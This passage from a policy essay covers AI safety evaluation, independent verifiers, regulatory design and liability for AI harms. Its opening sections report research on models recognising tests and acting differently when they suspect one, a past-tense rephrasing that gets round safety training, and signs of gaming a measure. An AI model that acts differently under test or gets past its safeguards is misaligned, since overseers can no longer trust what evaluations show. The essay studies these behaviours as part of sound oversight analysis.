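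Even without that problem, many tests are weak predictors. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) checked forecasts against how GPT-5 models later behaved in ChatGPT. One set of forecasts came from a standard safety test made up of prompts that had provoked misbehaviour before. When the frequency of a kind of forbidden content changed by at least half, the test correctly predicted the direction of the change only 54% of the time, little better than a coin toss. The test is designed to put models under stress rather than to forecast their behaviour, but companies and governments often read such scores as if they measured everyday safety.

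Williams and colleagues got 92% on the same comparison with a different method. They took real conversations with an earlier model, removed its last reply and had the new model write a replacement. The misbehaviour rates they forecast were generally within two to five times the real ones. But for one kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, they forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies and the real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, assuming the same rates as the previous model did about as well. The method also can't count events much rarer than three in 100,000 replies, so it offers little help with disasters.

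Models are fairly good at telling tests from real use. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 746 records of tests and real conversations and asked which were which. Each model's score is the chance that it rates a random test as more test-like than a random real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. The models scored from 0.76 to 0.89, and each company's newest model scored highest among that company's models. These scores measure what models can notice when asked, since none of them was told to look for tests in normal work.

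Evidence is mixed on whether models behave differently when they suspect a test. *SayDo* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that control simulated robots, found that DeepSeek V4.1 Flash acted unsafely in 24% of the dangerous tasks where it seemed to suspect a test and 39% of the others. But those tasks may have differed in other ways, and *SayDo* found no consistent effect on outcomes. In one case the model reasoned that refusing might be the right answer in a test, but decided that this test probably called for pouring the liquid, and poured it.

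Experiments that change a model directly give stronger evidence. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews work in which researchers altered models' internal signals of being in a test. This changed the models' safety behaviour, but the size and direction of the change varied between models. But *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding that when reasoning models say they are in a test, it has little effect on what they do. This uncertainty already affects evaluations in practice. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model so often mentioned being in a test.

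Paying developers more for each extra point on a safety test is a bad idea for now. A test works better as a minimum standard, since a model that fails is probably unsafe, but one that passes may be unsafe too. A regulator could also require developers to publish forecasts of misbehaviour before release and penalise forecasts that prove much too high or too low. The forecasts would be checked against behaviour in real use, which is harder to fake than a test result. But the developer holds the records of real use and often writes the software that grades them, so the regulator would need independent access to both.

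### Signs that a company or model is gaming a measure

Each of these signs can have an innocent explanation, so they are reasons to investigate and not proof of cheating.

- Results in use are much worse than in the test. Some gap is normal. One of the researchers who tested the diesel cars said in WVU Today's *WVU emissions researchers help address automotive industry and regulatory challenges* (2017) that road emissions three or four times the laboratory figure would not have been surprising. Regulators should decide in advance how large a gap triggers an inquiry.
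- Scores improve while the cases behind them get easier. Bypass patients became healthier as surgeons' results improved. For an AI company, the equivalent is moving risky customers or tasks to a product that the measure leaves out.
- Performance drops when the tester changes a detail that shouldn't matter. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that putting a harmful request in the past tense can be enough to get around a model's safety training. Small drops may just be chance.
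- The model mentions tests more often during safety tests than in real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) makes this comparison for a new model and finds similar rates, except in tests of attempts to trick it into breaking its rules. There the model sometimes remarks on the trick, which may be a good sign.
- Reported near misses fall, but outsiders find as many as before. If outsiders also find fewer, the company may really have become safer.

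## Paying for honest independent checks

If a government pays the developer in the running example to do the extra testing, or fines it for not testing, the government has to find out whether the testing happened and what it showed. It can send its own inspectors or rely on a verifier, an independent organisation that checks the developer's safety claims. Many industries use verifiers, and the company being inspected usually chooses and pays the verifier.

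A verifier in that position can lose business by being strict, even if nobody offers a bribe. Companies with something to hide look for a lenient verifier, and the others have little reason to pay more for a strict one unless customers or regulators value its approval more.

### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required its most polluting factories to have an outside auditor measure their emissions in three seasons each year. An audit firm could serve the same factory for at most three years in a row, and the state could strike off any auditor that filed false reports, but each factory hired and paid its own auditor. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) found that factories paid about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit. Taking and analysing the samples properly would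 have cost about 40,000 rupees at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably skipping some measurements.

Working with the state's pollution regulator, Duflo and colleagues ran a two-year experiment on all 473 eligible plants in two industrial regions. About half the plants, chosen at random, kept the old system. The rest got a new one with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
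- The auditor received a flat fee of 45,000 rupees from a common fund, whatever it reported.
- Engineering colleges made unannounced visits to measure 20% of the readings again, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the colleges'. The most accurate half received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

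The colleges also re-measured a sample of plants audited under the old system, and found 59% of readings for airborne particles above the legal limit, while auditors had reported 7%. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' particle readings fell just below the limit (between 75% and 100% of it), compared with 19% of the colleges' readings. Across all pollutants, 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant to be within the limit.

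The new system cut these false reports by about 80%. Some cheating probably continued, because auditors still put 39% of particle readings just below the limit, compared with 14% for the colleges. Several audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported higher pollution under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives rather than from hiring better auditors.

Pollution also fell, by 0.21 standard deviations on average. A few extremely dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this, and capping the most extreme readings reduces the estimate to as little as 0.11. Almost all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest reports gave a plant a reason to clean up only if the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power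 in fewer than 10% of cases when a plant was slightly over the limit, but in more than 70% when a plant was over ten times the limit.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so the experiment can't show which of them mattered most. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, after falling for a year, which is some evidence that the bonus helped. In theory, each change depends on the others. Without re-checks, an auditor can take a higher fee and report as before. If factories choose their auditors, auditors can still win clients by being known as lenient. And a randomly assigned auditor can't do honest work for a fee that doesn't cover the cost of measuring. Duflo and colleagues tentatively put the benefits at $7,300 per plant and the costs at $1,300, but warn that auditors and re-checkers might learn to collude over a longer period.

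Gujarat adopted much of the new system across the state in 2015. *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, from J-PAL, a research centre that specialises in randomised trials, reports that software now assigns the auditors and each plant pays a fixed fee. J-PAL's *Gujarat adopts reforms after impact study shows they reduce pollution* adds that the guidelines require re-checks. Plants still pay for their audits, but that seems to matter less than the fact that they can't choose the auditor or bargain over the fee.

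AI is a harder case in two respects. First, another team can repeat a chimney reading, but only part of an AI verifier's work can be checked this way. A second verifier could repeat a developer's safety test or confirm that the developer ran it, but whether the remaining risk is acceptable is a matter of judgement. Paying verifiers to agree with a second opinion on that question would reward them for guessing what the second verifier will think. Second, there are far fewer companies. Gujarat had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants, whereas a verifier of leading AI developers might have two or three clients and be unable to survive losing one. Verifiers also need time to learn a developer's systems, so assignments should probably last several years. Duflo and colleagues suggest the same for financial auditors, who have to learn a client's books.

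### Credit ratings

More competition between verifiers may make their checks less reliable, as credit-rating agencies suggest. These agencies grade how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the business until a third, Fitch, grew large enough to compete with them. Bo Becker and Todd Milbourn found in *How Did Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?* (2011) that as Fitch's market share rose, the other two agencies gave higher ratings, and their ratings became worse at predicting defaults. Fitch didn't gain market share at random, though, so other differences between industries may explain part of the pattern.

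Duflo and colleagues cite two more studies with similar findings. Strobl and Xia compared ratings of the same companies by two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the borrower-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Griffin and Tang studied a single agency and found that its surveillance team judged complex debt securities more accurately than the team closer to the business side.

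Competition among checkers rewards those who give buyers what they want. This encourages accuracy when the buyer is an investor who will lose money on a bad loan, but it partly rewards favorable assessments when the borrower is buying. An AI developer that needs a certificate is more like the borrower.

### Regulatory markets and safe harbours

The best-known design for private oversight of AI is "regulatory markets", proposed by Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. The government sets the outcomes it wants and licenses several private regulators. Each AI company must choose one and may switch. The regulators compete on price and service, and can write rules, monitor companies and penalise violations. Hadfield and Clark hope this competition will produce better oversight methods, some using AI, sooner than a government agency could develop them.

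In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes making independent checks voluntary. A developer may apply to a licensed private body, which publishes technical standards and audits the developer once a year. A developer that meets the standards gets a safe harbour, a legal protection that prevents people harmed by a customer's misuse of the model from suing the developer. The protection doesn't cover a developer that was reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or one whose model escapes during testing and harms outsiders.

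Ball argues that AI is becoming a basic technology like electricity or the telephone, and that nobody expects a phone company to compensate victims of phone fraud. This comparison explains why Ball would protect developers from suits over misuse, but not from suits over accidents they cause themselves. The comparison is imperfect, because a developer can train its model to refuse to help with fraud, while a phone company can hardly listen to every call.

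A safe harbour can reward developers for choosing a lenient verifier but not a strict one. Suppose the $10bn disaster in the running example would come from a customer's misuse. Without certification, the developer expects to pay $20m a year in damages (a 1% chance of losing the $2bn that courts can reach), so certification saves it at most $20m. If the verifier insists on the extra testing, which costs $40m, the developer is better off without certification. If a lenient verifier grants the certificate for $1m without the testing, the developer gains $19m a year by getting certified. The risk stays at 1%, and the victims lose their right to compensation unless they can prove something as serious as gross negligence.

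The protection is worth least to a developer for the disasters that worry people most, because the developer could never have paid for most of the damage. It better rewards precautions against frequent, moderate misuse, where the developer would otherwise pay in full. Ball also expects certificates to help developers win cautious business customers, which would add to the certificates' value.

Ball suggests that full protection could apply only up to, say, $500m of property damage. Above that, courts might presume that a certified developer took reasonable care but let victims prove otherwise. Developers would keep some incentive to prevent large harms, and a bad certificate would do less damage, but fewer developers might join.

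### Whether losing a licence is enough of a threat

Weil (2026) argues in *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that verifiers will be lenient if developers choose and pay them, just as rating agencies were lenient before the 2008 financial crisis. Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical goods at manufacturers' expense, avoids this problem largely because shoppers don't want products that might hurt them. That safeguard is missing when AI harms third parties. Weil thinks a safe harbour makes leniency worse because it replaces a general reason to reduce risk with a reason to do only what earns the certificate.

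Supporters reply that the government can revoke a lenient verifier's licence. Under Ball's proposal, all of that verifier's clients would then lose their protection from lawsuits, which would give a careful developer a reason to avoid a verifier with careless clients. Weil answers that the government could catch lenient verifiers only if it had the expertise to question their technical judgements and the independence to resist powerful companies. A government with both would have much less reason to hand the work to private verifiers.

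The Gujarat experiment partly supports each side. Under the old system, the state could already revoke dishonest auditors' licences, and they lied anyway, so that power achieves little if nobody looks for false reports. But the regulator didn't have to repeat every audit, because having engineering colleges re-check one in five was enough when combined with the other reforms. A government that can't assess every AI model might still be able to re-check a few assessments thoroughly, particularly if it can hire outside experts who don't work for the developers.

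Waiting for disasters to expose lenient verifiers would take too long. If a lenient verifier had five clients, each with a 1% yearly chance of causing the $10bn disaster, it would take about 20 years on average for one of them to expose it. Officials may also hesitate to use Ball's penalty, because revoking the licence of a verifier that serves half the industry would expose all those developers to lawsuits. Developers may guess that officials will hesitate. Ball calls the penalty a "blunt instrument" and expects governments to use it only for serious misconduct.

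How large the threat has to be depends on how often the government re-checks. A verifier gains by doing honest work if

chance of discovery × loss if discovered > money saved by skimping

Suppose a thorough assessment of the developer costs the verifier $3m a year and a superficial one $1m, so skimping saves $2m. If the government re-checks one assessment in five and always spots a superficial one, the verifier must stand to lose more than $10m to make skimping unprofitable. That is probably more than its whole fee for the job, so refusing to pay for bad work is not enough. The verifier must also have a valuable licence to lose, which requires fees that leave an honest verifier a decent profit. If re-checks catch only 60% of superficial assessments, the necessary loss rises to about $17m.

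These checks use up part of the benefit of the extra testing, which was worth $10m a year to society after its own cost. A $3m assessment each year, plus a re-check of similar cost every fifth year, costs an average of $3.6m a year. The testing and checks together are still worthwhile, but they would not be if the assessment cost four times as much.

Weil's own proposal is to make insurers the verifiers, because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. A later section covers it.

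### Paying for vigilance

The government could also pay verifiers directly for each violation they catch. This seems efficient, since it would pay nothing to a verifier that finds no violations. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) uses a model of a regulatory market to compare this "bounty" with a payment for vigilance, which every private regulator receives but must return if it misses a violation it should have caught.

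Each private regulator first decides whether to be thorough or careless. Being thorough costs 1 unit more and gives it a 60% chance of catching an unsafe company, while a careless regulator catches nobody. AI companies see this choice and then decide how to behave. They can always be safe, always be unsafe, or be safe only when they face a thorough regulator. The government pays 1.2 units. With these numbers, Bova and colleagues' formulas give a private regulator the following profits:

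| How AI companies behave | Bounty, thorough regulator | Bounty, careless regulator | Vigilance pay, thorough regulator | Vigilance pay, careless regulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Always unsafe | −0.28 | 0 | −0.57 | 0 |
| Safe only under a thorough regulator | −1 | 0 | 0.2 | 0 |

In the bottom row, which matters most, a thorough regulator frightens companies into behaving well. Under the bounty, it then finds no violations and collects nothing, so it would have done better to be careless. A bounty above about 1.7 units would make thoroughness profitable against companies that are always unsafe, but no bounty would make it profitable in the bottom row. With vigilance pay, the thorough regulator keeps its fee because there were no violations to miss, while the careless one has to pay it back.

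If careless regulators never catch anyone, vigilance pay works whenever it exceeds the extra cost of being thorough, which is 1 unit here. If they sometimes catch violations by luck, it has to be higher. More precisely, the payment must exceed

extra cost of thoroughness / (1 − p²)

where *p* is a careless regulator's chance of catching an unsafe company. The chance is squared because the model has two companies competing, and the regulator must catch both to keep its fee.

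Bova and colleagues then simulated a market in which companies and regulators copy whoever is doing best. Under the bounty, regulators ended up careless and companies stayed unsafe wherever they would have been unsafe without any regulation. Vigilance pay made thorough regulators common but not universal, because once companies are safe out of habit, a careless regulator earns 1.2 units and a thorough one only 0.2 (top row of the table). Regulators then relax, and unsafe behaviour can return.

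Vigilance pay also requires somebody to discover the violations that the regulator missed, which is a demanding condition. Bova and colleagues acknowledge that the government would need to monitor AI companies independently. This is close to Weil's point about expertise. Although the market is supposed to let companies choose their regulators, the model matches companies with regulators instead. It therefore leaves out the shopping for lenient verifiers that Weil fears, even though Bova and colleagues expect companies to pay more for a favourable evaluation. The model gives a good reason to prefer vigilance pay to bounties, but doesn't show that either would still work if developers could pick the verifier.

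The accuracy bonus in Gujarat was closer to vigilance pay than to a bounty, because an auditor at a clean plant could earn the full amount by correctly reporting that it was clean.

### American laws and bills in 2026

The most detailed U.S. proposal is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bipartisan House bill that uses the term "independent verification organizations" for verifiers. Its verification rules would apply to developers that, over the previous three years, took in more than $5bn in revenue and spent at least $10bn developing AI.

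Each of these developers would have to retain a licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions against catastrophic risk are adequate. A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license the verifiers, after finding that they are independent of the AI industry, and could revoke their licences. The verifier would report at least every six months to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer couldn't hide an unfavourable report. The verifier could ask for unredacted records and access to systems and staff, and would have to disclose any important limits on what it saw.

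The developer, however, would choose the verifier. The bill's section on verification doesn't specify who pays, though the word "retain" suggests that the developer does, and nothing in that section stops a developer from replacing a strict verifier with a gentler one. The bill forbids payments that depend on the result of a separate yearly audit, which checks whether developers follow their own safety plans. It has no matching rule for verifiers, but it instructs the Under Secretary to write rules on conflicts of interest and disclosure of funding. Even if payments for results were banned, a developer could still reward a gentle verifier with next year's contract, which matters more.

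Some parts of the bill would have the opposite effect. The Under Secretary could order an extra assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the re-checks in Gujarat, although the bill doesn't set a minimum number of these assessments or require a different verifier to do them. A verifier would lose its licence if the models it had verified proved to have inadequate protection, unless it had spotted the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer failed to carry out. This resembles vigilance pay, because it penalises the verifier for missing problems, not for finding too few.

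The bill would protect licensed verifiers from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by the models they assessed, except for deaths and serious injuries that resulted from wilful misconduct. A verifier would then have nearly nothing to fear except losing its licence. Without some protection, few organisations might accept the work, since a single $10bn claim would ruin them. But with it, if the government fails to check verifiers' work, victims can't do so through the courts.

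The verification section also doesn't require a developer to change what it does after a bad report. The developer must explain how it will respond to each recommendation, and the verifier must give an opinion on the response. The Under Secretary's rules could add a duty to follow the recommendations. If the risk is imminent, the verifier must alert the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model.

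Sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on July 23, 2026, and it went to two House committees (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It was still in committee in September. If Congress does not pass the bill before the current term ends in early January 2027, it will lapse, and supporters would have to introduce it again.

Two state schemes offer developers a legal benefit instead. Weil describes Connecticut's as the most advanced because the state has enacted it, as part of a wider AI law in spring 2026. The other, California's SB 813, was backed by Fathom, a nonprofit where Ball was a fellow when he published his proposal.

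| Scheme | Who chooses and pays the verifier | Who licenses it | What verification does for the developer | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | The developer chooses and presumably pays | The Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security | Meets a legal duty | In House committees in September 2026 |
| Connecticut pilot | Typically the developer | The consumer-protection department, for up to five verifiers | Helps in court but doesn't fully protect it from liability | Law enacted in spring 2026 |
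| California SB 813 | Typically the developer | The state attorney general | Would have protected it from injury and damage suits | Failed in 2026 |

All three let the developer choose its verifier, the part of the old Gujarat system that the experiment removed. Connecticut's weaker legal benefit at least limits what a developer can gain from an undeserved certificate. With only five verifiers, the state could also assign them to companies itself fairly easily. Virginia has asked a state commission to study the idea and could still choose a different approach.

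### A checklist for verification schemes

- **Can the company choose its verifier or replace one it dislikes?** Random assignment is safest. If there are too few verifiers for that, the regulator can make the choice, or fix a term of several years that the company can't cut short.
- **Does the fee cover honest work?** Compare the going price with the cost of doing the job properly. If the price is much lower, somebody is probably skipping the job.
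- **Who re-checks the verifier?** The re-checker should have no hope of working for the company, and should arrive unannounced.
- **What does the verifier lose if it misses something?** Multiply that loss by the chance of discovery and compare the result with what it saves by skimping.
- **Does it also lose by finding something?** A verifier that expects to be replaced after a critical report has a reason to write a mild one, even if its fee for this year is safe.
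- **What can it see?** It needs access to models that the company uses internally, and to failed tests as well as successful ones. It should be able to publish any refusal.
- **Who reads the report, and what must they do about it?** Ask what happened after the last bad report. If nothing did, better verification will not help much.
- **How much does a certificate protect the company?** The less reliable the checks, the weaker the legal protection should be.
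- **Who can stay out?** About 30% of the plants in the Gujarat experiment filed no audit in a given year, even though the law threatened them with closure. In a voluntary scheme, the riskiest companies may be the ones that never apply.

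## Making developers liable for harm

Liability lets a developer decide how to make its systems safe and makes it pay if somebody gets hurt, whereas a verifier or inspector has to decide beforehand what a safe developer would do. Tort law, which lets victims recover their losses from whoever caused them, already does this for cars, drugs and explosives. Weil and Arnold (2025), in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, compare liability with a carbon price, which charges companies for the damage their emissions do. Nobody can tax AI risk this way because nobody can measure it in advance, but Weil and Arnold expect courts to be able to trace most AI harms to a particular company's system afterwards. Liability also needs less political agreement than a detailed rule. Legislators who disagree about the danger can still agree on who should pay for harm, because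 a developer that is right to think its model harmless will expect to pay nothing.

### Negligence and strict liability

Under a negligence rule, a company pays for harm only if it took less care than a court thinks it should have. Under strict liability, it pays for whatever harm it causes, however careful it was. Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, surveys the economics of both. In the simplest case, either rule produces the right amount of care, which is the amount that minimises

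cost of care + (chance of harm × size of harm)

Under strict liability the company pays both parts of this sum, so it too wants to minimise the sum. Under negligence, the court works out the best amount of care and makes it the legal standard. The company meets the standard because it then pays nothing for any harm that still happens.

In the running example, testing costs $40m a year and halves a 1% chance of a $10bn disaster. The developer's expected yearly costs depend on the rule and on how much it can pay:

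| What the developer can pay | Rule | Yearly cost without testing | Yearly cost with testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10bn | Strict liability | $100m | $90m |
| $10bn | Negligence | $100m | $40m |
| $2bn | Strict liability | $20m | $50m |
| $2bn | Negligence | $20m | $40m |

These figures assume that every victim sues and that courts find a developer negligent if and only if it skips the testing. A developer that can pay $10bn will test under either rule.

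Negligence and strict liability have different effects on how much risky activity takes place. Even with testing, the model causes an expected $50m of harm a year, and under negligence the developer pays none of it. Suppose the developer collects all of the model's $70m in annual benefits. Under negligence it runs the model because it keeps $30m after spending $40m on testing, although society loses $20m a year once the harm is counted. Under strict liability it would face costs of $90m, so it would withdraw the model or restrict it to safer uses. Shavell first worked this out in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980). Courts ask whether a driver drove carefully, but hardly ever whether the trip was worth making. For AI, the equivalent of the decision to make the trip is how many agents a company runs and how long it leaves them unsupervised.

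Negligence rules also don't encourage care that a court can't observe, such as how often a driver checks the mirror (Shavell's example). For an AI company, this might be how hard its staff look for dangers that no standard test covers. Strict liability rewards this effort because the company pays less in damages when it causes less harm.

The case for strict liability is weaker when victims could also have prevented the harm. If they always receive full compensation, they have less reason to be careful. Courts can refuse to compensate careless victims, but even careful victims may still take part in a risky activity too often, as when pedestrians walk too many miles along dangerous roads. Shavell proved that no liability rule based only on how careful each side was can lead both sides to choose the right amount of activity, so the choice of rule depends on whose activity matters more. The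 developer's activity clearly matters more when a disaster hits people who never used the model. The answer is less obvious when a customer relies on a chatbot for legal advice.

American courts mostly reserve strict liability for activities that are uncommon and that remain dangerous even when people are careful, such as blasting. Weil argues in *Your AI Breaks It?* that developing frontier AI is such an activity. Using AI is common, but only a few companies train the most capable models, so a court's answer may depend on whether it considers use or development. Shavell (2018) thinks, in *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, that courts are wrong to require that the activity be uncommon. The economic argument for strict liability doesn't depend on that requirement, since a common activity can do just as much uncompensated harm.

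### When the developer can't pay

The last two rows of the table show the judgment-proof problem. Even under strict liability for the whole $10bn, testing saves the developer only $10m a year in damages. Weil points out in Noema that such a company also has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. A $100bn disaster would cost this developer no more than a $10bn one.

Negligence does a little better than strict liability, because testing removes the developer's expected damages instead of halving them. The shortfall is $20m under negligence, compared with $30m under strict liability. The developer would need $4bn at stake for testing to be worthwhile under negligence, and $8bn under strict liability. This advantage depends on courts knowing that a careful developer would have done the testing, which is doubtful while the industry has no settled standards.

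Some AI developers could pay far more than $2bn, so the problem arises for them only in larger disasters. Compulsory insurance, the subject of the next section, would also increase what victims can collect.

### Charging for near misses

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence*, Weil proposes making developers pay for the risk of a catastrophe before one happens. When an AI system causes limited harm but could have caused a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to the victim's compensation. The developer would still be solvent, so it could pay.

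Suppose the developer in the running example loses an average of 0.2 near-miss cases a year, or one every five years, and testing would cut this to 0.1. There are then 20 near misses for each disaster, with or without testing. Since $8bn of the damage from a disaster is uncollectable, each near miss should carry a twentieth of that amount:

extra damages per case = uncollectable loss / near misses per disaster

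= $8bn / 20 = $400m

The developer expects to pay $80m a year in punitive damages without testing (0.2 × $400m) and $40m with it. Testing therefore saves it $40m in punitive damages and $10m in ordinary ones, which is $10m more than the testing costs. Its total expected bill now equals the harm expected from disasters, so it also has the right incentive to limit risky activity.

The court doesn't have to get the figure exactly right, because any award above $300m makes testing worthwhile for the developer. But if the court underestimates the danger by half and awards $200m, the developer still won't test. If it overestimates the danger by a factor of two and awards $800m, the developer would be willing to pay up to $90m a year for testing that is worth $50m to society, or it might abandon a useful model.

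Estimating the danger is hard because the catastrophe didn't happen. The court needs to know how large it could have been and how many near misses of this kind there are for each disaster. Past records can't supply that ratio for a kind of disaster that has never occurred. Liability was appealing partly because nobody had to agree on such probabilities, and near-miss damages give up some of that advantage. A legislature could help by publishing a schedule of awards for different types of incident, so juries wouldn't have to invent an estimate in each case.

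The method also works only if near misses are much more common than disasters. If there were fewer than four near misses for each disaster, the extra damages would exceed $2bn and the developer couldn't pay them. Weil acknowledges in comments on the proposal that it can deter large incidents only if they are associated with smaller, more likely ones. If an AI system behaved well until it was powerful enough to cause a catastrophe, there would be no earlier incident to sue over.

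The near misses must also have the same causes as the disasters. Suppose a filter costing $5m a year would prevent half the near misses but none of the disasters. It would save the developer $40m a year in punitive damages, so the developer would install it. Testing would then cut near-miss cases only from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, saving $20m in punitive damages and $10m in ordinary ones. Because testing costs $40m, the developer wouldn't do it, and the chance of disaster would stay at 1%.

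Weil concedes in *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* that developers might eliminate warning shots in this way without doing much about catastrophic risk. Weil would therefore base the award largely on how much preventing the smaller harm would also reduce the larger risk. In the example, a court that knew about the filter would see that there were now only ten near misses for each disaster, and would raise the award to $800m. The filter would then save nothing in punitive damages, and testing would be worthwhile again. But the court would have to find out about the filter and understand what it does.

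American constitutional law is a further obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said that few punitive awards of ten or more times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A near miss that did $10m of damage could then support about $90m in punitive damages, far short of $400m. Testing would save the developer only $19m a year in total.

Large awards for small injuries also give the victim a windfall. Some states reduce it by taking a share. Utah, for example, takes half of any punitive damages above $50,000 (Courtemanche and Garuccio 2026, *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*). The developer pays the same amount if the case goes to judgment, but both sides have more reason to settle secretly. A victim who would keep about $200m of a $400m award might accept $250m, and the state would get neither its share nor a public account of what went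 wrong.

### Evidence from medicine

Medicine is one of the few fields where researchers can compare similar people under different liability rules. Many American states have capped the damages that patients can win for pain and suffering. If liability makes doctors more careful, patients should suffer more harm after a state adopts a cap.

*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable harm to patients rose by about 16% after states capped malpractice damages, while malpractice payouts per doctor fell by 31%. The study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 (Florida, Georgia, Illinois, South Carolina and Texas) with 26 that didn't. It used hospital records from 1999 to 2010 and 22 measures of patient safety, according to *The California Malpractice Cap on Noneconomic Losses* (Needleman, 2022). In a 2015 Jotwell review of an earlier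 draft, the law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom noted that safety declined gradually and that deaths didn't noticeably increase. Zabinski and Black acknowledge that some other change in those five states might be responsible for the rise in harm.

*Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Healthcare Quality?* (Frakes and Jena, 2015), by contrast, found that caps had no clear harmful effect on any of four outcomes. It used hospital records from 1977 to 2005 to track deaths from selected conditions, avoidable hospital admissions, injuries to mothers during childbirth and other preventable complications of delivery. The data were precise enough to show that an increase of more than about 7% in any of them was unlikely.

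Frakes and Jena also studied a change in the standard of care. States used to judge doctors by what other local doctors did, and about 16 switched to a national standard during the period. Where care had been worse than average, the switch required doctors to improve, and they did. Deaths fell by about 7%, avoidable admissions by about 42% and the two childbirth measures by about a third. The paper's figures for the last three are larger because they are changes in logarithms reported as percentages. Where care had been better than average, the new standard allowed doctors to do less, but there was little sign that they did.

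Frakes and Jena compare caps on damages to a cut in speeding fines, and the national standard to a new speed limit. They suspect that caps had little effect because the law judges doctors by the customs of their profession. Most doctors want to follow those customs anyway, so the size of the penalty hardly matters.

The two studies disagree partly because they cover different periods and injuries. Frakes and Jena's data end in 2005, just as the five states that Zabinski and Black studied were adopting caps, so they can't show whether care gradually declined there. But the studies conflict directly on injuries to mothers. *Malpractice Liability and Health Care Quality* (Mello, Frakes and colleagues, 2020) reports that these injuries account for most of Zabinski and Black's evidence of worse childbirth care. In Frakes and Jena's data, they became slightly less common after caps.

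Reviews of the wider literature mostly support Frakes and Jena. Mello, Frakes and colleagues reviewed 37 studies, most of which found no link between liability and quality of care. Of the 20 that looked at deaths outside childbirth, 15 found no evidence of a link and five found limited evidence. In one particularly strong test, active-duty patients, who can't sue military doctors, had no more birth injuries or complications than patients who could sue. Courtemanche and Garuccio, in work funded by a hospital association, also conclude that caps don't generally make patients worse off.

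Needleman objects that many of these studies were too small to detect a moderate effect, so their failure to find one doesn't prove there is none. This criticism is fair, and Zabinski and Black's study is better suited to finding small changes in rare complications. Still, the evidence suggests that reducing damages has little effect on doctors' care, except perhaps on non-fatal complications, and that raising the standard can have a larger effect.

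Developers may respond more strongly to liability than doctors do. Engstrom reports that only about 2% of patients injured by negligence sue, and that most doctors have insurance whose price doesn't depend on their own record. A $400m award would affect an AI developer much more directly. But if courts judge AI developers by what other developers do, they will repeat the weakness that Frakes and Jena identified, because a developer that tests as little as its rivals would count as careful. Legislators could avoid this by setting a standard that doesn't depend on industry custom, or by choosing strict liability.

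### Objections and replies

Victims may be unable to prove what caused their harm. In *Operational Agency*, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) imagine a user who asks an AI system for a report on market trends. The system creates other agents, which copy large amounts of protected material. Nobody can sue the agents because they aren't legal persons. The user gave an innocent instruction, and the developer can argue that it supplied a general-purpose tool. Mukherjee and Chang propose that courts divide responsibility among the people and companies behind the system by examining its goals, what it could predict and what safeguards it had.

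Under strict liability, victims don't have to prove carelessness, but they must still prove causation. If they can prove it in only half of cases, testing saves the developer $25m a year instead of $50m, and the extra damages would have to rise from $400m to at least $700m to make testing worthwhile. Requiring developers to keep records of what their agents do, and letting courts presume causation if the records are missing, would reduce this problem more cheaply than larger awards.

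Lawsuits are also slow. A developer that discounts future money at 15% a year treats a payment due in five years as costing about half as much as one due today. The $50m saving then shrinks to $25m, and testing no longer pays. Adding interest from the date of the harm would restore most of the incentive. Weil and Arnold emphasise one benefit of waiting, which is that a court deciding after the event knows more than a regulator writing rules beforehand.

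Lawsuits are also expensive. Frakes and Jena cite an estimate that the system spends about a dollar on lawyers and administration for every dollar victims receive. The ratio should be lower for a few very large cases. If there are 0.1 near-miss cases a year and each costs $50m to litigate, litigation costs an average of $5m a year, which is still half of the testing's net benefit to society.

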